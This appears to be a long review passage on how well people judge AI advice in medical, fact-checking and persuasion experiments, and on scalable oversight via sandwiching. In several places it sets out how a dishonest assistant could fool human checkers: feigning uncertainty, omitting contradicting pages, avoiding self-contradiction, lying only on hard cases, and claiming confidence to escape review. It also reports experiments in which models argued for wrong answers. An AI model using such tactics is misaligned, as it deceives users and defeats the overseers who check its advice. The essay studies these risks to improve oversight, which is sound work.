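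Bentegeac and colleagues may have understated how often wrong advice from the AI turned a doctor's correct answer into an incorrect one. They report that this happened to only one of 69 initially correct answers. But doctors in the AI group were right at first about a quarter of the time, so if they supplied roughly half of the trial's 556 answers, 69 is about the number of all their initially correct answers, including those where GPT-5 was right too. Fewer than 69 would then have been followed by a wrong suggestion, so the true rate would be higher than one in 69. This rate will be harder to measure in trials of better models, which will contain fewer errors to study.

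Members of the public have done worse than doctors. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) tested 1,298 people on ten medical scenarios, asking them to identify the likely condition and decide what to do about it. Some used one of three language models, and the rest, the control group, used any source they liked. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right next step in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. On both tasks, people using the models did no better than the control group.

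The relevant rate for honesty in these conversations is how often the assistant recommended the right answer to the person it was talking to, which depends on what that person told it and asked it. The 94.9% figure does not measure this. The researchers attribute the failure to how people and models interacted, and found that neither medical exams nor tests with simulated patients predicted it. A model that is able to produce the right answer can therefore fail to help people even without deceiving them.

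### Better than people alone, worse than the AI alone

The medical trials fit a wider pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to combine studies with different scoring systems. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

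When people did better than the AI on their own, the two together did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

One set of experiments in the review used the same interface for two tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. When classifying birds, people improved from 81% alone to 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice. If so, the hotel reviews are the more relevant case for overseeing a system that knows more than its overseers.

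The same team has since automated the review, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier review. The results are much the same. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most studies never tested the AI by itself. The team's own checks of the agents' work were small.

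A team that performs worse than its AI must be rejecting some correct advice. This might be a side effect of careful checking, or the team might be rejecting advice at random, like the judge in the earlier table who accepts four claims in five. Both reviews pool overall performance, so they can't distinguish these explanations. To do that, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the AI was right and the cases where it was wrong.

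### Adopting an error or sharing it

Even that split can mislead. If an assistant suggests a wrong diagnosis and the doctor gives the same one, the doctor may have relied on the assistant, or may have been about to make the same mistake anyway, because people and machines both get hard cases wrong.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a trial in which thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An OpenAI voice model played the patient, following a written case description and answering only what the doctor asked. In 140 of the 260 consultations, selected at random, a separate AI system listened in and displayed possible diagnoses, with brief reasons and questions the doctor might ask. This system had no access to the case description.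 In the other 120, the doctors worked without it. The doctors were told not to look anything up in either condition.

At the end of each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses. Three other family doctors judged them without knowing whether the doctor had used the assistant. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, at least one diagnosis was correct in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it. The confidence interval for this 12.3-point gain runs from 2.7 to 22.6 points. For the first diagnosis alone, the gain was 9.2 points, which could be due to chance. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant.

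The assistant would probably help less in an ordinary clinic, because the cases were deliberately difficult and most doctors can look things up. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant. With the assistant, doctors did 43.9 points better on the hardest quarter of cases and 7.7 points worse on the easiest quarter. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers defined a hard case as one that the unassisted doctors had got wrong. If those few doctors were merely unlucky on a case, it would count as hard and then seem to show a large benefit from the assistant.

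The assistant also ran during the 120 unassisted consultations, but the doctors never saw its suggestions. Its main suggestion was wrong in 47 of these consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 19 of the 47. When doctors could see the suggestions, the main one was wrong in 51 consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29. The adjusted match rates were 38.8% when the suggestions were hidden and 55.8% when they were shown.

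Without the comparison to cases where the suggestion was hidden, all 29 matches would have looked like over-reliance. The comparison implies that doctors would have made most of those errors on their own, and that seeing the suggestion raised the error rate by about 17 percentage points. The interval around that estimate runs from −2.7 to +36.8 points, so the trial is compatible both with no over-reliance and with a wrong suggestion misleading more than a third of the doctors who see it.

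In the same counts, doctors agreed with a correct main suggestion in 73 of 89 consultations (82%) when they could see it and in 47 of 73 (64%) when they could not. Seeing the advice raised agreement by about 18 points when it was right and, before adjustment, by about 16 points when it was wrong. The honesty advantage was 0.25 with visible advice and 0.24 with hidden advice, so these figures give no sign that seeing the advice made doctors better at telling good advice from bad.

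Uplift can arise in exactly this way. On a question with two answers, suppose that advice raises both w_T and w_F by the same amount, d. The judge gains d in the share q of cases where the assistant is right and loses d in the rest:

Change in accuracy = q·d − (1 − q)·d = d·(2q − 1)

This is positive whenever the assistant is right more than half the time, although the honesty advantage is unchanged. Diagnosis is open-ended, so the formula fits the Madrid trial only loosely. It applies more directly to the decisions in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed over 41,000 of them from ten datasets. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether a defendant would be rearrested. The AI was right 77% of the time.

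Their estimates imply that advice made people about 5.5 points more accurate when the AI was right and about 5.3 points less accurate when it was wrong. If the AI is right 77% of the time (q = 0.77), this gives an uplift of roughly three points and almost no change in the honesty advantage. People mostly kept their own opinion when the AI disagreed with them, switching 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong.

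Berger and colleagues suggest having a person and the AI decide separately, without showing the person the AI's advice. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. In simulations on the ten datasets, this method was 4.45 points more accurate overall than giving people advice. It was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It therefore increases uplift while slightly reducing the honesty advantage, and it would do worse than ordinary advice if the AI were right less than about 53% of the time. One attraction against a dishonest assistant is that the AI can't argue for its answer, so to get a lie accepted, it would have to pick questions that people tend to get wrong by themselves.

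### Verdicts and evidence in fact-checking

Fact-checking experiments are better suited to this kind of analysis because claims are usually either true or false, and each person can judge dozens of them. These experiments also suggest that the form of the advice matters more than its accuracy.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check, and half of them were true. Some workers saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, and others saw ten Wikipedia passages without a verdict. Workers with no help were right 59% of the time, compared with 74% for those who saw the explanation and 73% for those who saw the passages. Workers took about one minute per claim with the explanation and about two and a half with the passages.

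The effect of ChatGPT's explanations depended on whether its verdict was correct. When it was, workers who read the explanation were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for workers with no help. When it was wrong, they were right 35% of the time, compared with 49%. Workers who read Wikipedia passages instead were right 79% of the time on the first set of claims and 54% on the second, so the passages helped less than a correct explanation but did not lower accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong.

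If ChatGPT's verdicts had been right half the time, those figures would give 61% accuracy with explanations and 66.5% with passages. The two nearly tied in the experiment because ChatGPT happened to be right on 78% of the claims.

Jain and colleagues took the same idea further with the fact-checking model described earlier, which was right 87.7% of the time. First they combined its ratings with those of unassisted raters, accepting the model's rating wherever more than 62% of its repeated runs agreed and using the raters' majority verdict for the remaining 280 sentences. On those 280, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority 71.3%, so the combination reached 89.3% overall, better than either alone.

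They then tested which parts of the model's output helped raters with these low-confidence sentences. Separate groups of about 70 raters each saw either no model output or one of nine selections from its search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and stated confidence.

Some forms of assistance made raters rely too much on the model. Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdicts together were right 86% of the time when the model was right, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the model was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help, and the two effects nearly cancelled. Showing a verdict with only a confidence score also caused over-reliance, even though the scores indicated low confidence on the sentences the model got wrong. Several warnings that the output could be misleading did not prevent over-reliance, and neither did a bonus for accuracy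 in a follow-up experiment.

Search results alone neither helped raters when the model was right nor hurt them when it was wrong. The same was true of a simple debate format, in which raters saw one case for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate". Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored both the search results and the debate. That is plausible for the debate, which contained twice as much text as any other form of assistance. It is less convincing for the search results, because raters who saw only those took longer over each sentence than any other group. They may have read the results carefully and found nothing useful.

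The form of assistance that helped showed raters search results and selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict. These raters were right 73.3% of the time overall, compared with 67.3% for raters without help. When the model was right, they scored 79.3%, eight points more than raters without help. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

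The table shows these results as acceptance rates. For people who had no help, or who saw only passages or quotations, "acceptance" means that they reached the same answer as an AI whose advice they had not seen.

| Help | Agreement when the AI was right, without → with help | Agreement when the AI was wrong, without → with help | Honesty advantage, without → with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live diagnostic suggestions (Cusacovich and colleagues) | 64% → 82% | 40% → 57% | 0.24 → 0.25 |
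| Verdict with explanation (Si and colleagues) | 61% → 87% | 51% → 65% | 0.10 → 0.22 |
| Wikipedia passages (Si and colleagues) | 61% → 79% | 51% → 46% | 0.10 → 0.33 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts (Jain and colleagues) | 71% → 86% | 39% → about 55% | 0.33 → about 0.31 |
| Evidence only (Jain and colleagues) | 71% → 79% | 39% → 36% | 0.33 → 0.43 |

In both fact-checking experiments, people were best at telling correct from incorrect when they got material to judge for themselves without a conclusion. But they also agreed with the AI less often when it was right, which is a drawback if the AI is usually right.

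### How the benefit faded with practice

When Jain and colleagues combined the model's confident ratings with a majority vote of raters who had seen the evidence, accuracy across all 1,918 sentences rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. This is one of the few cases in which people and an AI together clearly beat an AI that was better than the people. It's unclear how much of the two-point gain came from the evidence, because the 89.3% figure used ratings from the first round, while the 91.3% figure used a later round that was open to all previous participants, and many of the raters had practised by then.

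A further round suggests that practice mattered a lot. Individual raters' accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Combining their majority verdicts with the model's confident ratings gave 90.3%, and also showing raters the evidence raised this to 90.5%. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the model's full output with a confidence score now lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. A trial that measures the benefit of assistance once, with beginners, may therefore overstate how much the same people will gain after a few weeks on the job.

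The combined procedure is accurate overall, but no rater checks the 1,638 sentences on which the model is confident. The model judged 92% of these correctly, so roughly 125 errors went uncaught. For these sentences w_F is 1, as it is for a judge who believes everything. The procedure is sensible for an honest model whose confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, but a dishonest model could avoid review just by expressing confidence.

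### Errors that nobody chose

Splitting results by whether the AI was right takes little extra work, and it identifies judges who gain accuracy by believing everything the AI says. An overall score would hide how differently Wikipedia passages and ChatGPT's explanations protect people from error. But the resulting w_F is still based on accidental mistakes, and a skilful liar would probably mislead people more effectively.

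The evidence-only format did no harm when the model's verdict was wrong, perhaps because the evidence was often sound. A system that searches honestly can find the right pages and still draw the wrong conclusion, and a careful rater can then draw the right one from the same pages. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they split the cases only by whether the model's final verdict was right, not by the quality of what the rater saw. They also checked automatically that every quotation appeared word for word in the search results, so a dishonest assistant could not have invented one, but it could have left out a page that contradicted its conclusion. No rater in the experiment faced an assistant that did this.

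A dishonest assistant could also mislead people through its choice of format. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time when it explained its reasoning step by step. When it listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, they gave its wrong first choice between 63% and 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was correct. This gap appeared even though nobody had tried to make either format persuasive. Its size is uncertain, because GPT-4 did not make the same errors in both formats and only seven of its first choices in the list format were wrong.

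Whether doctors resist wrong advice also depends on the error. Unassisted doctors in Madrid made the same mistake as the hidden assistant about 40% of the time, so an assistant designed to suggest mistakes doctors already tend to make could meet little resistance. In trials with planted errors, researchers choose the mistakes, which at least guarantees enough wrong advice to measure w_F properly.

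## Experiments that give people deliberately wrong advice

Experimenters can get enough wrong advice to study by writing it themselves and choosing at random who receives it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave each of 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient description and a suggested diagnosis. Every physician got correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two, which were chosen at random.

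The experiment produced about 530 diagnoses made after wrong advice. The same X-ray came with correct advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others, so case difficulty can't explain why they did worse after wrong advice. Of the 138 radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times they got wrong advice, and 28% were right both times. The rest were right once, so the radiologists' error rate after wrong advice was about 50%. For the 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, the same calculation gives 62%. After correct advice, the radiologists were wrong only about 10% of the time, and the other physicians about 25%.

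These error rates are upper limits on w_F, because a physician can reject the suggested diagnosis and still choose another wrong one. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in which trainee doctors read breast images, counts only answers that match the AI's wrong suggestion.

### Wrong suggestions in medical diagnosis

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. The researchers showed them made-up suggested ratings, presented as the output of a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

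*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

Each pair of figures compares right advice with wrong advice. The radiologists saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors they would have made alone. But it does suggest that some of them could barely tell good advice from bad. For the inexperienced group, w_T was about 0.80, and w_F could have been as high. If most of their errors matched the suggestion, they were almost as likely to give the suggested answer when it was false as when it was true.

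A smaller experiment on brain scans does compare readers' performance with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated 20 scans under both conditions. Some of the AI's markings were false alarms, which flagged a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm. Inexperienced readers correctly called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. The false alarms therefore raised the inexperienced readers' error rate by 40 percentage points, although 30 readings per group is a small sample.

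An assistant can also mislead by leaving something out. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. These were real AI errors, though the researchers had chosen a test set with unusually many of them. Readers apparently took the lack of a prompt as a sign that nothing was wrong. A dishonest assistant could exploit this without making a false statement that someone might later check.

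Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, studied AI errors that followed a pattern. They asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to judge whether a patient's breathing failure was due to pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician saw six AI predictions, three of which came from deliberately biased models. One rated pneumonia as very likely if the patient was 80 or older (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model relied on.

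Clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. A normal model raised this by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 points when it came with a heatmap. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did not undo the harm, even when they showed that the model was responding to something irrelevant, such as low bone density. Without heatmaps, a biased prediction lowered accuracy about four times as much as a normal one raised it. A clinician who saw both kinds would need about 80% of them to be normal to be as accurate as without AI.

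The heatmaps in this experiment were accurate and pointed to the flaw. A dishonest assistant would choose an explanation that hid the flaw, so clinicians would probably find deliberate deception even harder to catch.

Wrong advice also misled doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Qazi and colleagues tested 44 of them in Pakistan in mid-2025 and published the trial in NEJM AI as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers offered half the physicians error-free recommendations and the other half a set with clinically significant errors inserted into three of the six.

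The physicians who were offered flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others.

These averages understate the effect of the errors, because half of the flawed group's advice was sound. If that group did as well as the other on the three cases with sound advice, its first-choice diagnosis was right only about 62% of the time on the three with flawed advice. In that case, w_F would be at most 0.38 and w_T about 0.9. The estimate includes physicians who never opened the recommendations, so the wrong advice probably misled a larger share of those who read it.

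Every group had access to ChatGPT, so the trial does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none. In the earlier Pakistani trial, physicians who had AI training but worked without AI scored 42.6% on reasoning, though on different cases, so even the physicians given flawed advice may have done better than they would have alone. Sánchez adds that the trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it.

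### Would any wrong information do the same?

Qazi and colleagues attribute their result to automation bias, which means accepting an automated recommendation while disregarding information that contradicts it. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any inaccurate information is known to have a similar effect. A wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter, for example, might mislead a doctor just as badly.

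An extra control group could distinguish between these explanations. Its members would read the same errors in the same words but believe a human colleague had written them. If they did just as badly, the AI label would not explain the harm. If they did better, some of the harm would come from trust in AI specifically. A second group, given no advice, would show how many of the errors physicians make anyway.

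Gaube and colleagues had already made the first of these comparisons in their X-ray study. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some physicians were told it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The stated source did not significantly affect diagnostic accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but this did not stop them from following it. People's stated trust in an assistant may therefore be a poor predictor of how they will respond to its errors.

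This supports the objection for short written advice. It doesn't settle the question for chatbots, because a long, fluent answer could be more persuasive than a colleague's note whatever its label, and an experiment that changes only the label would not show that.

Whether people trust AI in particular or advice in general matters little for overseeing AI systems, since a lie succeeds equally often either way. But it does affect the remedy, because a course on the weaknesses of chatbots would be of limited use if people readily accept plausible advice from any source.

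### False explanations and live persuasion

A wrong verdict is easier to catch when the model's explanation contradicts itself. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, people judged 35% of claims correctly when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong. In about 41% of these correct judgments, they had noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. One true claim, deliberately worded obscurely, was that the American politician Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT labeled the claim false, but its explanation gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a burial place in New York.

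A deliberate liar would avoid such contradictions. If everyone who relied on them to doubt the advice had been fooled instead, w_F would have risen from 0.65 to about 0.79, and the honesty advantage would have fallen from 0.22 to 0.08. This is the worst case, because some of these people would have found other reasons for doubt.

Vague answers can mislead too. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 40 political headlines to 2,159 Americans. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. The researchers did not plant any errors in ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other two, but it called four of the 20 true headlines false and was unsure about 13.

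Compared with people who saw no fact-checks, those who saw ChatGPT's were 12.75 points less likely to believe the four true headlines it had called false. They were 9.12 points more likely to believe the two false headlines it was unsure about. DeVerna and colleagues report no significant change in belief for the 18 false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false, perhaps because many people already doubted them. Fact-checks written by people widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points.

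The result for the two uncertain answers rests on very little data. But it suggests that when a flat lie would be risky, a dishonest assistant might make a false claim more believable by pretending to be unsure. The simple model of true and false claims doesn't include this option.

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3 deliberately argue for wrong verdicts as well as right ones. The model completed both "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because..." for each statement, and an automatic filter picked out the most relevant and least repetitive explanations. This produced one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 news headlines and 28 trivia statements. The 1,192 participants rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's feedback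 and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only a verdict, and others also saw an explanation. About half of the feedback was deceptive.

A false verdict with no explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. On false headlines, deceptive explanations were less convincing if they were logically invalid, meaning the verdict would not follow even if the stated facts were true. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected.

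According to the paper's title, the deceptive explanations were more convincing than the honest ones. If people had accepted them more often, the honesty advantage would be negative, but the experiment does not establish that they did. Danry and colleagues compared how far ratings moved. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after honest feedback but down by three after deceptive feedback. A deceptive explanation can therefore cause a bigger change without being more persuasive. The researchers also did not preregister this comparison.

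Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured how often people accept a persuader's advice in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. In their main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted with a persuader, either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money for succeeding in either case.

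Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. Claude was more persuasive in both cases, but its lead was larger when it argued for wrong answers. Its honesty advantage, the gap between the two rates, was therefore smaller, at 43 percentage points compared with 50 for humans.

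People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time, equivalent to an honesty advantage of 0.40. Talking to Claude barely changed the honesty advantage. People became more accurate when Claude argued for the truth and less accurate when it argued for a falsehood, but they were about as good as before at telling true answers from false ones. The size of the change is uncertain because Liu and colleagues report that people accepted Claude's truthful arguments 88.6% of the time but were right 82.4% of the time after hearing them, and these figures should be equal on a two-answer question. The honesty advantage is 0.43 using the first figure and 0.38 using the second.

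The table gives acceptance rates where the published figures allow an estimate. "Up to" marks experiments in which some errors may not have matched the wrong advice.

| Experiment and judges | w_T | w_F | Honesty advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced radiologists | 0.80 | up to 0.80 | about 0 or more |
| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced radiologists | 0.82 | up to 0.55 | 0.28 or more |
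| Gaube and colleagues: radiologists | about 0.90 | up to 0.50 | about 0.41 or more |
| Gaube and colleagues: other physicians | about 0.75 | up to 0.62 | about 0.13 or more |
| Qazi and colleagues: physicians with AI training | about 0.91 | up to about 0.38 | about 0.52 or more |
| Liu and colleagues: quiz takers with Claude | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Liu and colleagues: quiz takers with human persuaders | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
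| Liu and colleagues: quiz takers with DeepSeek v3 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

The DeepSeek figures come from a second experiment and cover only trivia and illusion questions. Human persuaders had an honesty advantage of about 0.62 on those questions, so DeepSeek also did slightly worse than people by this measure.

### How close the errors came to the best available lie

The experimenters chose their errors in very different ways, and each left a deliberate liar some room for improvement.

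| Kind of error | Experiments | What a deliberate liar could do better |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own mistakes | Si and colleagues; DeVerna and colleagues | Remove contradictions and other signs of error |
| Wrong ratings with no argument | Dratsch and colleagues | Give convincing reasons, and lie only where the wrong rating looks plausible |
| A systematic bias | Jabbour and colleagues | Hide the irrelevant feature behind the prediction |
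| Wrong diagnoses written or inserted by the researchers | Gaube and colleagues; Qazi and colleagues | Try many errors on doctors and keep those that work |
| Arguments for a false answer | Danry and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | Choose which questions to lie about, and learn from each success |

Arguments written to persuade are the closest to the best available lie, and accidental mistakes are generally the furthest from it. But this order does not predict which experiment had the highest w_F. Wrong ratings without any argument may have fooled inexperienced radiologists 80% of the time, while Claude's arguments fooled quiz takers less than half the time. Quiz takers often knew the answer already, whereas a BI-RADS rating requires a fine judgment that novices are unsure about. The kind of error shows how much more effective a liar could be on the same task, but differences between tasks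 mostly reflect the judges and questions.

None of these researchers tested many falsehoods on similar judges to find the most effective one. The differences between cases suggest that such a search would find more effective lies. In the X-ray experiment, physicians did fairly well on one case whether the advice was right or wrong. On two others, which involved parts of the chest where readers often miss disease, accuracy depended heavily on whether the advice was right. An assistant that lied only on cases like those would succeed more often than the averages in the table indicate.

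The persuaders in the quiz had no such choice, because they were randomly assigned when to lie. Claude probably hadn't found its most persuasive style either. It used more words of total certainty, such as "completely", than the human persuaders, and this statistically accounted for part of its lead. Liu and colleagues warn that such words may only be a marker for something else in Claude's writing. If the words themselves help, an assistant could easily use more of them.

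Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, which is one tactic a capable liar might use. Because every radiologist got the correct suggestions first, the experiment can't show how much this order affected their response to the wrong ones.

### What frequent errors and warnings do to vigilance

An assistant with planted errors is wrong unusually often. A quarter of the advice was wrong in the X-ray experiment, and about half was wrong or biased in the studies by Jabbour, Qazi, Danry and Liu. Sánchez criticises the mammography experiment because 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than a system in clinical use would make.

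This is a fair criticism of any estimate of overall harm. If the inexperienced radiologists responded to each suggestion in the same way but only 5% of suggestions were wrong instead of 30%, their accuracy would be about 77% instead of 62%. But w_F could well be higher when errors are rare, because people who seldom see an error have less reason to look for one.

The quiz provides some evidence of this. The instructions told participants that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful", and about half the arguments they saw were for the wrong answer. The rate at which they accepted Claude's false answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while the rate for true answers did not fall significantly. Given the average of 45.7%, this trend implies that Claude's lies succeeded about 53% of the time on the first question and 39% on the tenth. Unlike the suspicion that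 Levine describes, this wariness applied mainly to the lies. An assistant that lied once in a hundred conversations would give people little chance to learn such wariness, so the first-question figure is a better guide than the average to how often its lies would succeed.

Seeing errors can also make people think less of good advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up to the X-ray experiment, all the advice was correct. Participants in the original experiment had rated the same kind of correct AI advice lower, possibly because they had also seen wrong advice. Physicians were more accurate when the advice was labeled as coming from AI in the follow-up, but not in the original.

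Other features of these experiments may make people less careful than they would be at work. No patient suffers if a radiologist misreads a test image, and participants may assume that researchers would not give them bad software. So w_F could be higher or lower in practice.

General warnings have not worked well. Those tested by Jain and colleagues did not prevent over-reliance, and the Pakistani physicians made errors despite their course. Warnings about particular cases look more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, offered ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases to 72 physicians who had received AI training. The recommendations for three of the cases again contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a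 red, amber or green light. Each rating averaged assessments by three language models from different families.

The group with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. Because this group got both kinds of information, the trial can't show how much each contributed. The lights told physicians which recommendations to doubt, so the gain doesn't necessarily mean that they got better at spotting errors themselves. The lights also depend on the three models detecting the error, and a lie that all three missed would get a green light. The researchers altered ChatGPT's answers by hand, and other models may detect such changes easily.

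## Studies of non-experts and AI critics supervising a stronger model

The doctors and fact-checkers in these trials often knew enough to judge an AI's advice for themselves. Alignment researchers are more interested in judges who know less than the AI they supervise, and sandwiching began as a way to practise with such judges. Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) used medical advice as an example. GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, had been trained on a vast amount of text about illness and could probably have given better advice than strangers on Reddit. But it had learned to imitate internet text, so it tended to answer like a random internet user. Cotra wanted researchers to find ways for people to get the best advice a model can give, even when it knows more than they do.

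To test for success, Cotra suggested choosing a task on which the model is sandwiched in ability between the non-experts and the experts they try to match. The non-experts can use any tools the researchers devise, but the experts take no part until the end. Cotra hoped techniques that worked in several such tests would keep working once no expert was better than the model.

That hope is less secure if the stronger model is trying to mislead people. Cotra conceded that the proposed projects "aren't specifically optimized for unearthing and correcting treachery", in which a model behaves well only until its training is over. Cotra expected milder forms of treachery to appear first, which would give researchers something to study.

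### People who could question the model

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version at Anthropic. An answer key replaced the experts, and participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. They answered multiple-choice questions from two existing tests, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU's questions come from practice exams, from high-school to professional level. QuALITY's questions are about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read a whole story.

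Five people took each test, answering 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. The researchers dropped one person from each group for doing too well alone (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY), because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. They acknowledge that this made it harder to see cases where the model failed to help.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
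| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Individuals scored 18 points higher on MMLU and 28 points higher on QuALITY with the model's help than without it. They also beat the model alone, which was unusual in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed.

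Bowman and colleagues presented these results as a sign that researchers could usefully study scalable oversight with the models of the time, but denied that simple conversation would be good enough for overseeing more capable ones. They also pointed out that participants saw the correct answer after each question, feedback that people would not get when supervising a model on questions nobody can answer. The feedback seems to have taught these participants little, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

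Participants sometimes accepted false claims because the model sounded confident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it, overtaking their accuracy. The four people's combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 assisted MMLU questions, but was right on only 81% of those.

Participants said they checked the model by asking about each answer option separately, as a true-or-false question, and by resetting the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. They also described learning to trust its facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. If these checks produced the uplift, the experiment would be encouraging for oversight, but the averages don't show how often participants caught a wrong answer.

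### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

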